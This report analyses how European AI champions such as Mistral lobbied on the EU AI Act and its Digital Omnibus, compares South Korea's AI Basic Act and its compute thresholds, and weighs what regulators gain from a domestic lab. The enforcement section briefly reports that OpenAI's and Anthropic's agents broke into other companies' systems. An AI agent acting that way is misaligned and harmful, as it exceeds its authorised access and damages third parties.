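The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It regulated AI mainly by use, with strict duties for a tool that screens job applicants and none for a spam filter. A general model can do both jobs, so in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", the general models that other companies build on.

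The law also needed the agreement of national governments. At a meeting on 9 November 2023, representatives of France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's side reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing's commentary *AI Act at risk* (2023) blamed this opposition on pressure from national AI companies, especially Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

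The three governments then set out their alternative in a joint paper. Developers would follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, according to a Euractiv report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023). Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports that the governments argued the risks came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself. Under this approach, the law would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it, according to Meyer's *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023). Developers would still have had to produce model cards, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*.

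Negotiators reached a compromise in December after 36 hours of talks. It imposed binding documentation and copyright duties on every developer of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models above the 10^25 threshold also got the safety duties. The three governments failed to keep the rules voluntary, but Parliament gave up most of the other obligations it had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights.

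Mistral and Aleph Alpha were content with the result. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes Mensch calling the final Act "perfectly manageable for us" and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, calling it "fine". It also reports that GPT-4 was then the only system above the threshold. But the threshold is fixed at 10^25, and Mistral's Large 4 has probably passed it. Unless the Commission uses its power to raise the threshold, Mistral will have been free of the safety duties for less than three years.

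### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft on 26 February 2024, 11 weeks after the political agreement on the EU's AI Act and two weeks before Parliament voted on the final text. Microsoft would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models on its cloud service. This embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to the American companies.

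The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the negotiations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, people involved had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making much the same arguments. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft.

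The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the companies had an arrangement. American companies may have eased off because they saw the French government arguing for what they wanted. Euronews (2025) wrote that Microsoft had "invested heavily" in Mistral, but Microsoft's €15 million was only about 4 per cent of the €385 million Mistral had raised in December 2023. With or without an arrangement, the joint paper would have spared OpenAI, Microsoft's much larger partner, binding duties on its models.

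### The call to stop the clock

The duties for general-purpose models were due to start in August 2025, and most duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, were due to start a year later. In July 2025, 46 executives asked the Commission to pause both for two years. ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reports that Mensch was among them, along with the heads of Airbus, ASML and Lufthansa. They wrote that the EU's complex rules jeopardised "the development of European champions" as well as other industries' use of AI, according to SpaceDaily.

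Their practical complaint was reasonable. In a passage of the letter quoted by Pinsent Masons, they pointed out that the duties were only a month away and the Commission had not yet published the Code of Practice. But the campaign was only partly European. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that General Catalyst, an American venture-capital firm that had led Mistral's funding round the year before, organised it.

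In June the Commission said it was open to a pause if the compliance tools weren't ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). On 4 July its spokesperson ruled one out: "There is no grace period, there is no pause," according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The duties for general-purpose models began on time, and Mistral signed the Code. The Act already gave developers some leeway, since the Commission could not enforce these duties for another year. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Mistral's Medium 3.5 and Large 4 are too recent to qualify for that later deadline.

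### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The executives had more success with the high-risk rules. On 18 November 2025, at the Berlin summit on digital sovereignty, French digital minister Anne Le Hénanff joined Germany in backing a 12-month delay, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. The next day the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, just before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The table compares the earlier rules with the main changes described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

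| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | From August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |
| Watermarks from AI systems already on sale | From August 2026 | From December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take steps to support it |
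| Simpler paperwork and lower penalties | Small and medium-sized companies | Also "small mid-caps" |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | No specific ban | Banned |
| Safety duties for models above 10^25 operations | In force | Still in force |

The law weakened the duty on staff knowledge, which had applied since February 2025, but the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is nearly right to conclude that it rolled back nothing already in force. The safety duties on the most powerful models survived. The delays mostly leave people less protected from biased hiring tools or faulty medical devices, and have little effect on hazardous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

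The Omnibus helped Mistral less than a law written for its benefit would have. With about 1,000 staff, Mistral exceeds the 749-employee limit for small mid-caps. It benefits indirectly because hospitals and manufacturers can buy its models for high-risk uses without having to meet the full requirements yet.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Both were real problems. Manufacturers can't easily follow an unfinished standard, and that would have been true without Mistral. When the talks stalled in April, the dispute was over the Act's overlap with other product laws, according to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

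### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models, order changes and impose fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

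In the best-known inquiry so far, the AI Office is investigating two American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, after their agents broke into other companies' systems (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked both labs for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what the labs had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The focus on American labs isn't evidence of leniency towards Mistral, because the known break-ins involved the American labs' models.

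Large 4 would be a better test. Mistral published the model's weights after seeing some cyber misuse of the preview, so the AI Office has good reason to ask whether the safeguards still work after fine-tuning. But the office has only 145 staff, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That is sensible, but it would leave Mistral with less scrutiny even if nobody intended to favour it.

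The Act partly protects against national favouritism, because only the Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The French state owns an indirect stake in Mistral, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), but French ministers cannot exempt the company from those rules. They would have to persuade the Commission, which has its own interest in European labs. The Commission chose EUROPA and supports EFAI, and an EU-backed fund co-led Mistral's September funding round.

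### How much the champions caused

Comparing the champions' requests with the outcomes gives a rough measure of their influence.

| Date | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Regulate uses of AI, not models | Binding duties on models, with the strictest only for the largest |
| July 2025 | Two-year pause for general-purpose models | Refused |
| July 2025 | Two-year pause for high-risk uses | Delays of 12 and 16 months |
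| 2026 | Drop a French copyright bill | Senate had already passed it unanimously |

The copyright bill would make courts presume that an AI developer had used a protected work if there was a plausible sign of it, unless the developer could prove otherwise. Mensch opposed it on grounds of sovereignty, competitiveness and defence, and preferred a tax, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). The bill was due to reach the National Assembly on 19 November. The Senate's vote shows that French politicians will sometimes regulate AI developers despite having a national champion, although this bill isn't a safety law.

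The evidence of influence is strongest for 2023. Mistral had only 22 employees, yet it met a senior Commission official within about two months of its founding. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. Its lobbying papers, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, argued for regulating only the uses of AI, as did the three governments' joint paper. Stanislas Polu of Dust, another French AI company, attended a dinner with President Macron along with Mistral. He later wrote that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce a policy based on it the next.

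Cédric O's career also suggests that having a champion changed French politics on AI regulation. As France's digital minister in 2022, he said "we need more regulation". By 2023 he was a co-founder of Mistral and its main lobbyist, and he helped organise an open letter from 150 companies against the EU's AI Act. But his change of mind is hard to interpret, because in the meantime he had gained a personal stake in a lab and ChatGPT had come out.

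American companies wanted many of the same things and had started lobbying earlier. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, published in February 2023, two months before Mistral's founding, found that American technology companies had already weakened the Act's safety obligations. The Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes their later campaign against rules for foundation models. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules.

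These records come from groups that want stricter regulation, and they document access and spending rather than what changed a minister's mind. Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless thinks Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" in 2023. This is plausible, because a minister can defend weakening a law to help a French start-up much more easily than to help Google. But Italy took the same side without a lab as prominent as Mistral. Germany and France may also have worried about industries that use AI. Far more executives from those industries than AI developers signed the 2025 letter.

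The champions probably made the French and German governments more hostile to binding rules in 2023, and the final law weaker. Their influence on the Omnibus is much harder to separate from that of the other companies that wanted a delay. The Omnibus also did not change the rules that apply most directly to Mistral as a developer, which suggests that protecting Mistral was not the main aim.

### South Korea's law and its national teams

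In South Korea, the science ministry both regulates AI and runs the programme to build national models. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before the ministry chose the programme's five teams in August 2025. The ministry then settled many details of the law by decree, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026.

Two of the officials in charge of AI policy in 2025 had come from companies that led teams. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had run LG's AI research division, and the president's senior secretary for AI, Ha Jung-woo, had come from Naver. Such appointments give a government expertise but create a risk of favouritism. Naver was eliminated in January 2026 despite its connection to Ha.

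The act requires developers of the most powerful systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor safety incidents. Under the decree, these duties apply only if training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The system must also use the most advanced techniques and be capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, the ministry said no Korean model met these conditions.

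The usual formula for training computation supports this. LG's K-EXAONE, which it built for the programme's first evaluation, has 23 billion active parameters and trained on about 11 trillion tokens:

6 × (23 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 operations.

By the same method, SK Telecom's A.X K1 took about 2.0 × 10^24 operations and Upstage's Solar Open about 1.4 × 10^24. All three models are at 2 per cent or less of the Korean threshold and would also have been well below the European one, so the higher threshold made no difference to these teams at first.

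A later South Korean national model could be large enough to face safety duties in the EU but not in South Korea. If one team got 10,000 of the 260,000 chips South Korea plans to secure, and ran them as efficiently as in the estimate for Mistral, its model would pass the EU's threshold for these duties after about two weeks of training and South Korea's after about four and a half months.

The penalties are small too. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Companies can be fined, for example, for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI or for ignoring an order to correct a violation. Such a fine would be trivial for LG or SK Telecom compared with the roughly 530 billion won of the national programme. The ministry said the grace period was meant to give companies time to adjust, and many Korean start-ups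 had said they weren't ready.

These choices favour domestic developers, but there is no clear evidence that the ministry made them to protect its teams. The 10^26 threshold already appeared in California's SB 53 and in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The fines were in the act before the teams existed. In April 2025 a lawmaker proposed suspending the main duties for three years, but they took effect on schedule. South Korea shows that a country can have both an AI safety law and a national AI programme, though the law's strictest duties apply to none of the programme's first models.

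### What regulators gain from a lab at home

A domestic lab could also improve regulation by giving officials people to learn from. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, and concludes that governments that see more intense competition over AI invest more in their own capacity. Wang's examples include INESIA, an institute France created in 2025 to evaluate AI models.

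Wang's study supports the idea that competition can strengthen the state, but it doesn't show that having a champion is the cause. All four countries in the study increased their capacity, so there is no country without an increase to compare them with. INESIA also mostly coordinates existing public bodies. Britain opened its AI safety institute in 2023 and built one of the world's best model-testing teams without backing a champion like Mistral, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

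Labs also bring their expertise to rule-writing. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* lists Mistral and the Finnish company Silo AI among the companies invited to special workshops for model developers while experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. The drafters could have learned about model testing from any of the companies. A European lab may have added knowledge of smaller developers' costs, but it also had an interest in making those costs sound high.

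A home lab makes more difference when a regulator needs to compel a developer to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can demand documents from a foreign developer and have its models independently evaluated, including through access to source code. But Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Mistral would have fewer grounds to object, since its headquarters and main data centres are in the EU.

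Enforcing rules against a domestic lab is also easier diplomatically. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules in July 2026, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Fining Mistral would not provoke such a threat, though it might upset the French government. The best evidence of a home government's power over a lab comes from the United States, where an order in June led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. France has never publicly used comparable power over Mistral.

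Governments don't always need legal powers to get access to models. Mistral gave state authorities early access to Large 4, and American labs have let British officials test their models. But a domestic regulator has the advantage of being able to insist on access if a lab stops cooperating.

A government that owns a lab, as Abu Dhabi owns TII, may not need a regulator to control it. This matters in the UAE, which has no general AI law. But no government is publicly known to have ordered its own lab to withhold a model because it was dangerous.

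Direct instruction also has a disadvantage as a substitute for law, because a government can change its instructions in secret. To weaken the AI Act's safety duties, the Commission would have to publish a proposal and win over Parliament and national governments, as it did with the Omnibus. Outsiders might never find out if Abu Dhabi told TII to skip a safety test.
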